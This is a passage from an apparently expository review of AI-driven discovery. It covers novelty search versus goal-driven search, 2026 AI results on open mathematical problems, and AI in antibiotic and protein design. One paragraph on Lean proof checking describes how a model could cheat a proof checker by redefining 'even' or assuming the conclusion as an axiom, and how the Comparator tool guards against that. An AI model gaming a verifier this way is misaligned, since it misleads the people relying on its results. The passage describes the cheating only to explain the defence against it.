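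| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, and goal-driven search needed about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot has to pass through places with much lower scores to reach the goal. This makes the maze clearly deceptive, and the score was no more useful there than random numbers.

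The experiment's design favoured novelty search, however, because Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour by its final position, and success also depended only on final position. In a closed maze, a search that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the goal. When they removed two outer walls, robots could finish somewhere new just by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search nearly always failed.

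Other changes to the description of behaviour mattered much less, as long as the maze prevented easy but useless novelty. Novelty search did about as well when the description recorded 200 points along the robot's path. It also succeeded when the description distinguished only 16 squares of the maze, though it took about three times as many tests.

The goal-driven search also used a particularly bad score. Distance along the corridors would have led the robot to the goal, but calculating it requires already knowing the route, which is easy in a maze someone has drawn but impossible in most research. The experiment therefore shows that a natural-looking score can be worse than none, but not how often this happens outside mazes.

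Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. Rewarding distance travelled can favour robots that fall as far forward as they can, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling too, but once it has found several, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Novelty search again significantly outperformed the search that rewarded distance.

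### Picbreeder and the skull

On the website Picbreeder, users bred pictures by picking the most appealing of several images, which the program then varied. Other users could continue from any published result. One line of images passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and after 74 generations became a convincing skull. The users on that line had chosen the earlier shapes because they liked them, and weren't trying to make a skull.

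Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six Picbreeder images as search targets. They kept the same software and image encoding but replaced the human user with an automatic score for resemblance to the target. The search failed to reproduce the more complex images, even with 30,000 generations. It reproduced the simpler ones, but with much larger networks than the originals used.

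The algorithm had already produced these images once, so the failure was not caused by an inability to represent them. Woolley and Stanley argue that the score rewarded piecemeal resemblance and never favoured underlying regularities, such as symmetry, that later images could build on.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the skull is one success picked out after the fact from everything that Picbreeder's users had made. A fairer comparison would measure how often people browsing without a target happen to produce a picture that someone else has specified in advance, which is probably almost never. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that setting out to breed a flower or a butterfly on Picbreeder is futile. People who browse freely do find something good, often within 10 to 30 generations, but that is different from finding a particular picture.

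The experiment also changed two factors at once, adding a target and removing the people who could recognise a promising shape. Scoring pictures for symmetry or smoothness, or using a modern image model to detect whether they looked like anything, might have worked much better than comparing them with the finished skull. So the results are strong evidence against using resemblance to a distant goal as the only guide, but weaker evidence against having the goal.

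### Variety that serves a fixed goal

Many systems since then have kept the goal and added variety. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero chess players to win and to play differently from one another. Together, the players solved twice as many hard puzzles as the ordinary AlphaZero, including some of the Penrose positions, which people find easy to judge but chess programs often evaluate incorrectly.

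A group should solve more puzzles than a single player simply because it makes more attempts, so it is more informative that the varied team also beat a more uniform one. All its members were still trying to win at chess, but they specialised in different openings. Choosing the right player for each opening gave a gain of 50 rating points over AlphaZero, enough to score about 57% against it.

The evidence from program search is harder to interpret. The FunSearch team listed its separate islands of programs among the system's essential ingredients. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and the kissing problem, removing one part at a time and running each version three times. The version without evolution always gave the language model the same starting program and did clearly worse. But removing evolution discards all accumulated progress, both good programs and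 unusual ones. None of the tests disabled only the mechanism that maintains variety, so they don't show how much of AlphaEvolve's success is due to it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. It describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. New versions can branch from any of these, including ones that aren't currently the best. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. Without the archive, each new version had to build on the latest one, and the agent improved much less. That is a weak baseline, though, because one harmful change then affects every later version. A stricter test would compare the archive with a search that always returns to the best version so far.

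### Always editing the best program

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a baseline search that only asks a language model to modify the highest-scoring program found so far. This is about as goal-driven as a search can be, so the argument from deception predicts that it will get stuck.

One study compared a baseline with 30 search strategies on three mathematical problems. These were circle packing, an inequality about functions, and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Four language models were used on each problem, giving 12 pairs of model and problem. Every run within a pair produced the same number of candidate programs, between 160 and 1,600 depending on the model. Each strategy had five runs per pair, and the baseline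 had 30 or 100.

No strategy was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 pairs. The most promising one edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%. It beat the baseline on at least seven pairs in 91% of resampled comparisons. But with this many strategies tested, a few are likely to look good by luck, and the advantage was no longer significant after correcting for this. The full recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, uses islands and MAP-Elites. It beat the baseline on at least seven pairs in only 3% of comparisons.

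These results suggest that the problems aren't very deceptive for a generator as well informed as a language model. They don't prove that variety is useless, because five runs per pair can easily miss a modest benefit. The value of exploring also depended on the model. On the Heilbronn problem, some exploration helped both of the larger models.

Variety among *strategies* was more useful. Repeating one randomly chosen strategy five times gave an average score of 82.5%, while running five different ones once each gave 84.5%, about the same as the baseline's 84.4%. Gupta and colleagues then started 12 partial runs and stopped the weaker ones after each quarter of the run, leaving five, then two, then one. This schedule reached 85.8% with the same total budget. The gain is small, and the schedule was the best of the many they tried, but all the schedules reported in the main comparison beat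 the baseline on average. On the Heilbronn problem, however, the best schedule raised one small model's score from 24.5% to 35.1% and lowered another's from 56.1% to 52.4%.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach, measuring how much novelty 15 language models produced and whether it correlated with success. The eight tasks included planning delivery-style routes, improving prompts and finding equations that fit data. Each model ran twice on each task and proposed 300 candidates per run. The paper defined novelty separately for each kind of task. For routes, it depended on how many of the links between cities differed from those in earlier routes.

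None of the measures of novelty predicted the final score. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the search was already concentrated this way. The models, such as GPT-4o, were fairly old. They also differed in much besides novelty, so these results are correlational and don't isolate its effect. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that a search should collect whatever is new.

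### What counts as an equal budget

Researchers usually compare search strategies by giving each the same number of candidate programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the strategies can then use very different numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The cost of running the model depends on how many it uses. Evolutionary search includes earlier programs in each prompt, and the prompts get longer as the search goes on. Each candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for independent sampling, which writes each program from the task description alone. The usual comparison therefore gives evolutionary search roughly six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

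Oved and colleagues reanalysed 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary methods and five tasks. When evolution and sampling got the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations, including one where sampling did slightly better. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution's advantage was 23% to 28%. They think this is because editing a good program keeps improving it on that problem, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is nearly as good.

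These margins are probably too low, because the comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most of the tasks, while the evolutionary runs were still getting better. A companion paper by the same team, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), found that the gaps between strategies widen and narrow as the budget grows, and that on some tasks a different strategy comes to do best. The best strategy at one budget can therefore be the wrong choice at a budget ten times larger.

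Cost can also guide a search while it is running. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that credits each step with its improvement relative to its cost. When a line of search stalls, the controller samples more novel candidates, and it does this less as the budget runs down. It had the best final result in all 16 combinations of two language models and eight benchmarks. This is one of the better arguments for using novelty in program search when progress towards the goal has slowed.

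### Tasks that may be too easy

If independent attempts produce results within 5% of those from an evolutionary search, the task hardly needs stepping stones, at least at that budget. Such tasks can't settle a dispute about ambitious goals, so a defender of novelty search can accept nearly all of the results from 2026 without changing their position much.

Harder problems would be a better test, but comparing strategies on them takes far more runs. On the cap set problem, FunSearch succeeded in four of 140 runs. If a new strategy doubled that rate, an experiment would need roughly 800 runs of each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is probably one reason why the careful comparisons use circle packing, where the choice of strategy matters less, and why the record-breaking papers contain few comparisons.

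### Letting the model run the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people wrote the rules that decide which earlier programs the language model sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide. A coding agent can look up any earlier attempt in a database, run its own experiments, write tools, abandon a direction and choose when to submit a candidate. A session ends when the agent stalls or its accumulated text becomes too long to reread efficiently, and a new session starts with the same database. A separate server scores the submissions, so the agent has no control over the evaluator.

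One task was to make a program run in as few steps as possible on a simulated processor. All the systems used the same model and evaluator. With a budget of $100, AgentDiscover's best program took 960 steps, while the best programs from two evolutionary systems, EvoX and OpenEvolve, took 1,098 and 1,174. CORAL, where agents also direct their own search, reached 1,148. That was worse than EvoX, so letting agents plan the search doesn't guarantee an advantage over an evolutionary method. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit much of AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to its cheaper handling of memory.

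On 11 standard problems, AgentDiscover had the best result on seven and tied for the best on the other four. Each system could submit up to 100 candidates, but their budgets weren't equal because AgentDiscover's agent could try out ideas before submitting anything. Each result in the main comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to luck.

The agent's programs would have won seven past programming contests on the site AtCoder. For five of these, the researchers also compared the programs with entries submitted after the contest had closed, and the programs ranked first in two. At most two of the results are therefore superhuman in the sense of beating everything produced so far, which is still impressive for a general coding agent. Nobody has analysed the agent's search strategies, so it isn't clear whether it deliberately kept a variety of candidates or mostly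 improved the best one.

### Teaching a model the scientific method

Smith (2026) says in *The Little Scientist* that more structure can be worse than none. Smith's agent looked for an algorithm to find short recurring DNA patterns where particular proteins bind. For each attempt, it had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When it stalled, a second agent received a challenge to one of its assumptions, along with an idea from an unrelated field such as architecture. The procedure produced an algorithm that beat STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

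Smith then registered a plan to find out which parts had helped, and eventually compared ten versions of the procedure, with ten runs each and 15 tests per run. For comparison, asking the same model for 15 independent attempts and keeping the best would score 0.846 on average. The full procedure scored 0.794 and used more than seven times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions did not beat the independent attempts. The best version scored 0.890. It was a minimal loop that gave the model only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt. The ideas borrowed from other fields helped no more than a simple control instruction.

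The minimal loop's lead disappeared on a separate benchmark of real DNA, where the best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best from the minimal loop 0.874 and the best unconnected attempt 0.876. Smith concludes that such agents mostly extract and recombine what the model learned in training, but that is a lot to infer from one task and one model, GLM-4.7. Smith had also predicted that removing parts of the procedure would not improve it, so the finding that the full version did worse was unplanned and needs repeating. Still, Smith had a successful algorithm and a plausible explanation of how hypotheses had led to it before making the comparison, so the study is a useful warning against crediting a discovery to every feature of the system that made it.

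AgentDiscover and the minimal loop differ in size, but both leave most decisions about method to the model and keep the scoring outside its control. This supports giving a system more freedom to choose its methods on tasks where a program can score each attempt.

### The experiment nobody has run

These studies support fairly well the claim that variety often helps a search, with exceptions that depend on the task, the model and the budget. The varied chess players all had to win, and the coding agent with an archive had to fix bugs that people had selected. The results therefore don't show that a system must choose its own goals, although people sometimes cite them as evidence for this.

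Even pure novelty search uses a measure of difference that people chose. In the maze, it could not switch to selecting for graceful turns, just as AlphaZero could not switch to playing for draws. Of all these experiments, only Picbreeder had participants who were free to follow whatever seemed interesting, and they were its human users.

To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to give the same model the same budget in two conditions, one with a goal that people set and one in which the model could choose and change its own goal. The results would be hard to score. If the score counts only progress on the goal people set, the free system gets no credit for anything else it finds, as happened to the least constrained problem-writer in Bailey's mathematics experiment. If each system is judged by its own goals, the free one can choose goals it has already met.

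One way around this would be to have experts rate the results without knowing which system produced them. Another would be to keep a set of problems secret until both systems had finished, then test which system's results were more useful for solving them. Either test would need human judgement or a long wait, so it would lack the quick, automatic scoring that made the other comparisons practical.

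## Open mathematical problems posed to general AI models

The controlled comparisons mostly used small problems, but the dispute over self-chosen goals is about ambitious ones. In 2026, companies and academic groups tested general AI models on lists of much harder problems and counted how many the models solved. Unlike a collection of famous successes, these counts include failures. The objective was fixed in each case because people supplied the statement to prove or disprove.

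### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but kept the answers secret at first. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove larger theorems. The mathematicians stress that the questions test only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen a question and developed the concepts needed to state it.

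OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten First Proof problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. The company at first believed a sixth was correct too, but it was wrong. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts, so five out of ten isn't the model's success rate when working alone.

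For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Four systems had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system. One proof, about equations with random terms, took a different approach from the human solution and impressed the referees. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published, and several solutions borrowed that paper's wording without citing it. The systems also tended to write out routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest step.

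*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a third batch, released in October. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer scored zero. Both the problems and the marking had changed since the June batch, and the survey warns against combining the two batches into one success rate.

Mathematicians already had the answers to all the questions in First Proof. Like the protein contest that AlphaFold won, it therefore tests an ability and can't produce superhuman discoveries.

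### Open problems with a known number of failures

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's proposed limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August the company published ten more results, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, apparently in total, although Willison (2026) read it as the cost per solution. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried. The newsletter Understanding AI published a guess that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%.

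*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives a more reliable success rate because the list of problems was fixed in advance. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, 652 of which were open at the time. He chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

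Further attempts with Astra, often on larger budgets, brought the total to five.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
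| 571, on graphs without a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made 172 attempts on the remaining conjectures, between two and five on most of them, and all failed. If every attempt had had the average 3% chance of success, six successes in a row on one problem would have been almost impossible, so the success rate must have varied widely between problems. Astra could reliably solve a few problems whose solutions mathematicians had missed, but it made no verified progress on most of the others.

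The choice of list also matters a great deal. In an earlier test, an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formalised Erdős statements. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously solved.

### How a proof checker works

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, add them to get $2m+2n$, and rewrite this as $2(m+n)$, which is twice a whole number. In Lean, the first step uses the definition of "even" and the last uses the distributive law. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. This check doesn't depend on the proof's overall strategy, so a strange proof is no harder for the kernel to check than a conventional one of the same length.

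Checking an AI's proof also involves guarding against cheating. A model could redefine "even" to include every number, or assume the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so people still have to do that.

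Checking a Lean proof is easy, but writing one can be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result, whose ordinary proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cited a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model might therefore have solved more of the 68 conjectures if allowed to answer in ordinary prose. The time required to write Lean proofs is falling quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and 30 hours in November.

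The checker did not always guide the search. OpenAI's model found the arguments for the ten August results and translated them into Lean only after people had used it to prepare the manuscripts. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, gets a score for every program it tries. A model writing in ordinary prose has to assess for itself whether a partial argument is worth finishing. It may have learned to do this by training on problems with checkable answers, but the search for a particular proof can evidently succeed without an outside score at each step.

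### Three colours are enough

The solution to Erdős problem 74 is one example. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that any two points joined by an edge have different colours. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough, which happens exactly when it has no loop with an odd number of edges, so a square is bipartite and a triangle isn't.

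Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite. In such a graph, any $n$ points and the edges between them can be made bipartite by removing at most $f(n)$ edges, where $f(n)$ grows without limit but very slowly. They suspected that some of these graphs would still need infinitely many colours, however slowly $f$ grew. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if $f$ grows slowly enough.

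The proof goes roughly like this:

1. A standard argument reduces the question to finite graphs.
2. Remove a few edges to destroy the shortest odd loops, then a few more to destroy longer ones, and continue until no odd loops are left.
3. Colour what remains with two colours.
4. Put the edges back in stages, in reverse order. Since each stage restores only a few edges, the third colour can repair the conflicts. The proof keeps careful control of where that colour appears, so that the next stage can be repaired too.

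Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. Its novelty seems to be in how it arranges familiar ideas, particularly in how it controls the third colour. After a first look, they think the six successful attempts contain three distinct arguments, so the model didn't depend on finding one particular argument by luck.

They list the result as a disproof by counterexample because the conjecture fails for the function $f$. But confirming that it fails takes a proof about every graph of this kind, so a program couldn't do it by testing one object, as it can with a cap set. The label "counterexample" can therefore make a result sound easier to find by brute-force search than it was.

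### The release of 6 October

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. It used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). An effort on that scale provides little evidence about how often the method would work on other problems.

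The next release provided much more. On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model, nearly all of them produced by one agent from one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot setting. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the denominator, which is about 4,000 problems, along with a breakdown:

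- 63% of the 372 results fully solved the problem, and another 27% solved special cases.
- 42% came with a complete Lean proof.
- 21% were counterexamples.
- By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems and a full solution on about 6%. These rates aren't comparable with Astra's 3% on the Erdős list, because the problems and budgets differed and the October model didn't have to write its proofs in Lean to get credit. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Any such rate depends heavily on who chose the problems and how.

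Estimates of the share checked in Lean vary too. Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third, while 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese survey of the release, puts it at about 60%. The higher figure probably includes results that were only partly formalised.

One of the most celebrated results concerns the zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at infinitely many points in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all of them lie on the strip's centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region along each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side.

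This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. For example, there are about $5\times10^{77}$ primes below $10^{80}$, and the new bound on the error is around $10^{70}$, ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to around $10^{40}$.

The 199-page proof introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. Its stated main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The result also has a Lean proof. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

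### Famous problems and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems and could have favoured ones that suited its model, but the problems the model solved weren't all obscure. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. Such rankings are a rough guide, but some mathematicians had the same impression. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI's list contained almost all the major open problems in the field.

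djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes of dozens of open problems solved within a few months, either by AI or by people with heavy AI help, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. Such a total covers many systems and leaves out the failures, so it isn't a success rate.

Only about a fifth of the October results were counterexamples, and most were general proofs. Many counterexamples are single objects that a program can search for and score, as AlphaEvolve does, but no such score exists for general proofs.

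On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's Claude models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code and that the full proof would fill more than 250,000 pages.

The year's most famous result is weaker evidence of what a model can do on its own than the October release, because it isn't clear how much Alpöge contributed. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas, and it excluded one solution because the people involved couldn't tell whether the AI had done so.

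### What the counts mean for the four claims

The October results are evidence against the claim that fixed objectives keep a system narrow. They span 17 fields, including number theory, geometry, computer science and mathematical physics. Roman Sauer, who also wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own techniques in the model's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. A single model produced all of these results under one kind of instruction, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Every task was still a proof with the same standard of success, so a defender of the claim could call the system narrow in that sense. But that is a much weaker claim than the original one, since people don't usually call someone who can do research in 17 areas of mathematics narrow.

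The claim about deceptive paths is harder to assess. Many of these problems were ambitious, and a model with a stated goal solved them, often in a few hours. It may have tried many unpromising ideas on the way, but OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how direct its search was. The thousands of failures don't settle the question either, because a search can fail when the solution is long or requires knowledge that nobody has, even if no path was deceptive.

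An important change during the year was that AI took over some of the work of choosing questions. The First Proof questions in February were mostly lemmas, which their authors had put considerable effort into finding. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work it is often much harder to discover what a crucial lemma should say than to prove it. In October the model received whole conjectures and had to find the lemmas itself, but these lemmas still served a goal it had been given.

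People had still chosen the conjectures. Henry Wilton, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, points out that open problems are valuable because mathematicians have made them so over decades or centuries. Adamczewski and Bloom say their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Abouzaid, Srivastava and their colleagues have no concrete proposal for an experiment to test whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. The fourth version of the claim therefore remained largely untested at the end of the year.

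### Did anyone learn anything?

A proof can be correct without teaching anyone much. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that the point of mathematics is understanding, not theorems alone. By that standard the year's results look less impressive. The day after the October release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable.

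OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can improve on the known approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, said in messages published by Aaronson that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it pieced together a reasonable answer from claims scattered across the paper. She said the proof relied on a bizarre new code, "some alien craziness", and she suspects that a more natural proof exists. She also thinks mathematicians have a lot to learn from "the aliens".

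Mathematicians disagree about how original the proofs are. Sauer calls the two solutions that used his technique "deeply creative", while Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on the originality of the zeta result. These judgements may be closer than they sound, because Sauer says that mathematicians themselves apply the same few tricks again and again, and he was stunned by where the model had applied his. If finding an unexpected use for a known technique counts as creative when people do it, it should count here too. But one would also expect this kind of novelty from a model trained on the literature of every field, and it is weaker evidence that the model can invent a new theory.

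The best reply to the complaint about understanding is that mathematicians have used the older AI proofs in their own work. By 1 August, about ten weeks after the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI could list five papers that built on it. In one of them, Bloom and three co-authors showed that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for the real numbers. Bloom has also recast Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he finds more natural than the matrices in the original.

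That took weeks for a single 18-page proof. The October release contained 722 papers, and Nicholas Williams, also quoted in Proofs and Prompts, expects mathematicians to need a good while to digest them. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could use the ideas in many new ways once they understood them. He also rejects the suggestion that companies should leave open problems alone, arguing that anyone may try to solve a published problem.

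## Drugs, materials and biology, where each test is slow and costly

Researchers have to make a new drug or crystal before they can test it, and the tests can take years. AI systems pursuing goals set by people have still produced confirmed results in these fields, though fewer than in mathematics. It is also often harder to tell whether these results surpass what experts had already done.

### Ranking many candidates and testing a few

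Because each test is slow and costly, researchers usually rank a huge number of candidates with a surrogate for the real test, and test only those near the top in the laboratory.

Suppose a library holds a million compounds, and 0.1% of them are active against some bacterium. A surrogate catches 90% of the active compounds and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. The shortlist then contains 900 of the 1,000 active compounds and 9,990 inactive ones. In general, if a share $p$ of the library is active and the surrogate passes a share $s$ of the active compounds and $f$ of the inactive ones, the active share of the shortlist is

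$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

Here that is 8.3%, about 83 times the share in the whole library. Yet finding all 900 would still take about 10,900 laboratory tests.

A chemist who needs only one active compound is much better off. If a share $q$ of the candidates is active, the chemist needs $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-q)$ random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about 3,000 tests from the full library but only 35 from the shortlist.

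When active compounds are this rare, false alarms matter more than misses. Catching every active compound would raise the surrogate's shortlist to only 9.1% active, while passing 0.1% of the inactive compounds instead of 1% would raise it to 47%.

This arithmetic treats all active compounds alike. In practice, a surrogate is trained on molecules that people have already measured, so it probably misses active compounds most often when they are unlike those molecules. It can save thousands of tests and still steer the search away from the most original compounds. Optimizing hard for the surrogate's score can also select candidates whose high scores come from its errors.

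### Antibiotics from halicin onwards

In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues measured how well 2,335 molecules stopped *E. coli* from growing and trained a neural network on the results. The network then ranked about 6,000 compounds from a library of existing and experimental drugs. Of the 99 highest-ranked compounds that the team tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. Only two of the 63 lowest-ranked compounds they tested did so, which is good evidence that the ranking was informative.

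The researchers picked one of the 51 that had low predicted toxicity and little resemblance to the molecules in the training data. Other scientists had investigated it as a diabetes treatment. The researchers named it halicin. It worked in mice against two dangerous bacteria, *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Clostridioides difficile*. *E. coli* did not become resistant to halicin in 30 days, but began to resist the common antibiotic ciprofloxacin within a few days. The team then used the network to screen more than 107 million other molecules in four days. They tested 23 of these, and eight were active.

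The search found halicin partly by favoring unfamiliar structures. People wrote that preference for novelty into the selection, much as programmers choose the measure of difference in novelty search.

Halicin was an existing molecule, but later systems designed new ones. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) generated more than 36 million candidates. They designed some to kill the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea and others to kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, including drug-resistant strains (MRSA). They had 24 made, and seven killed bacteria selectively. One reduced gonorrhoea infections in mice, and another reduced MRSA skin infections in mice.

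Making the molecules was a serious obstacle. For gonorrhoea, the researchers asked chemical suppliers about 80 designs, and the suppliers could produce only two. The researchers could easily have generated another million designs, but that wouldn't have made the existing ones easier to synthesise.

The surrogate clearly helped find these new antibiotics. It's less clear that they are superhuman discoveries, because success in mice doesn't show that a drug is better than existing antibiotics in people.

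### Protein binders in weeks

Protein designs can be tested faster. A binder is a protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work. Within weeks, outside laboratories can make a small binder and measure how tightly it attaches.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. People supplied a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens and no further scientific guidance. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran specialised design programs, and used structure predictors similar to AlphaFold to decide which designs to submit. The design sessions took 24 or 48 hours. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them bound to their targets.

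| Setup | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical design campaign | 10–15% |
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |

The typical figure comes from a public database that covers other targets and methods, so the comparison is rough. RBX1, a protein used in a design competition, allows a better one. Mythos Preview's success rate on RBX1 was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the competitors, and its top design bound more tightly than the winner among 245 entries. Some of its designs for other targets bound several times more tightly than anything previously published. These are superhuman discoveries, although a tight binder is only an early step towards a drug.

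The success rate varied greatly between targets. None of 90 designs bound convincingly to maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth, water-loving surface that gives a binder little to attach to. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

Adaptyv Bio judged Claude at least expert-level at operating protein design tools, but answered "no, not yet" to whether AI could now solve all diseases. Better design does reduce the number of tests. In *Arc Discoveries*, Collison reports success rates of up to 22% for Germinal, an antibody design method from the Arc Institute, and says that laboratories may need to screen a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. Collison writes on behalf of the institute, but the arithmetic is plausible, since at a 22% success rate 13 tests are enough for a 95%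 chance of at least one success.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

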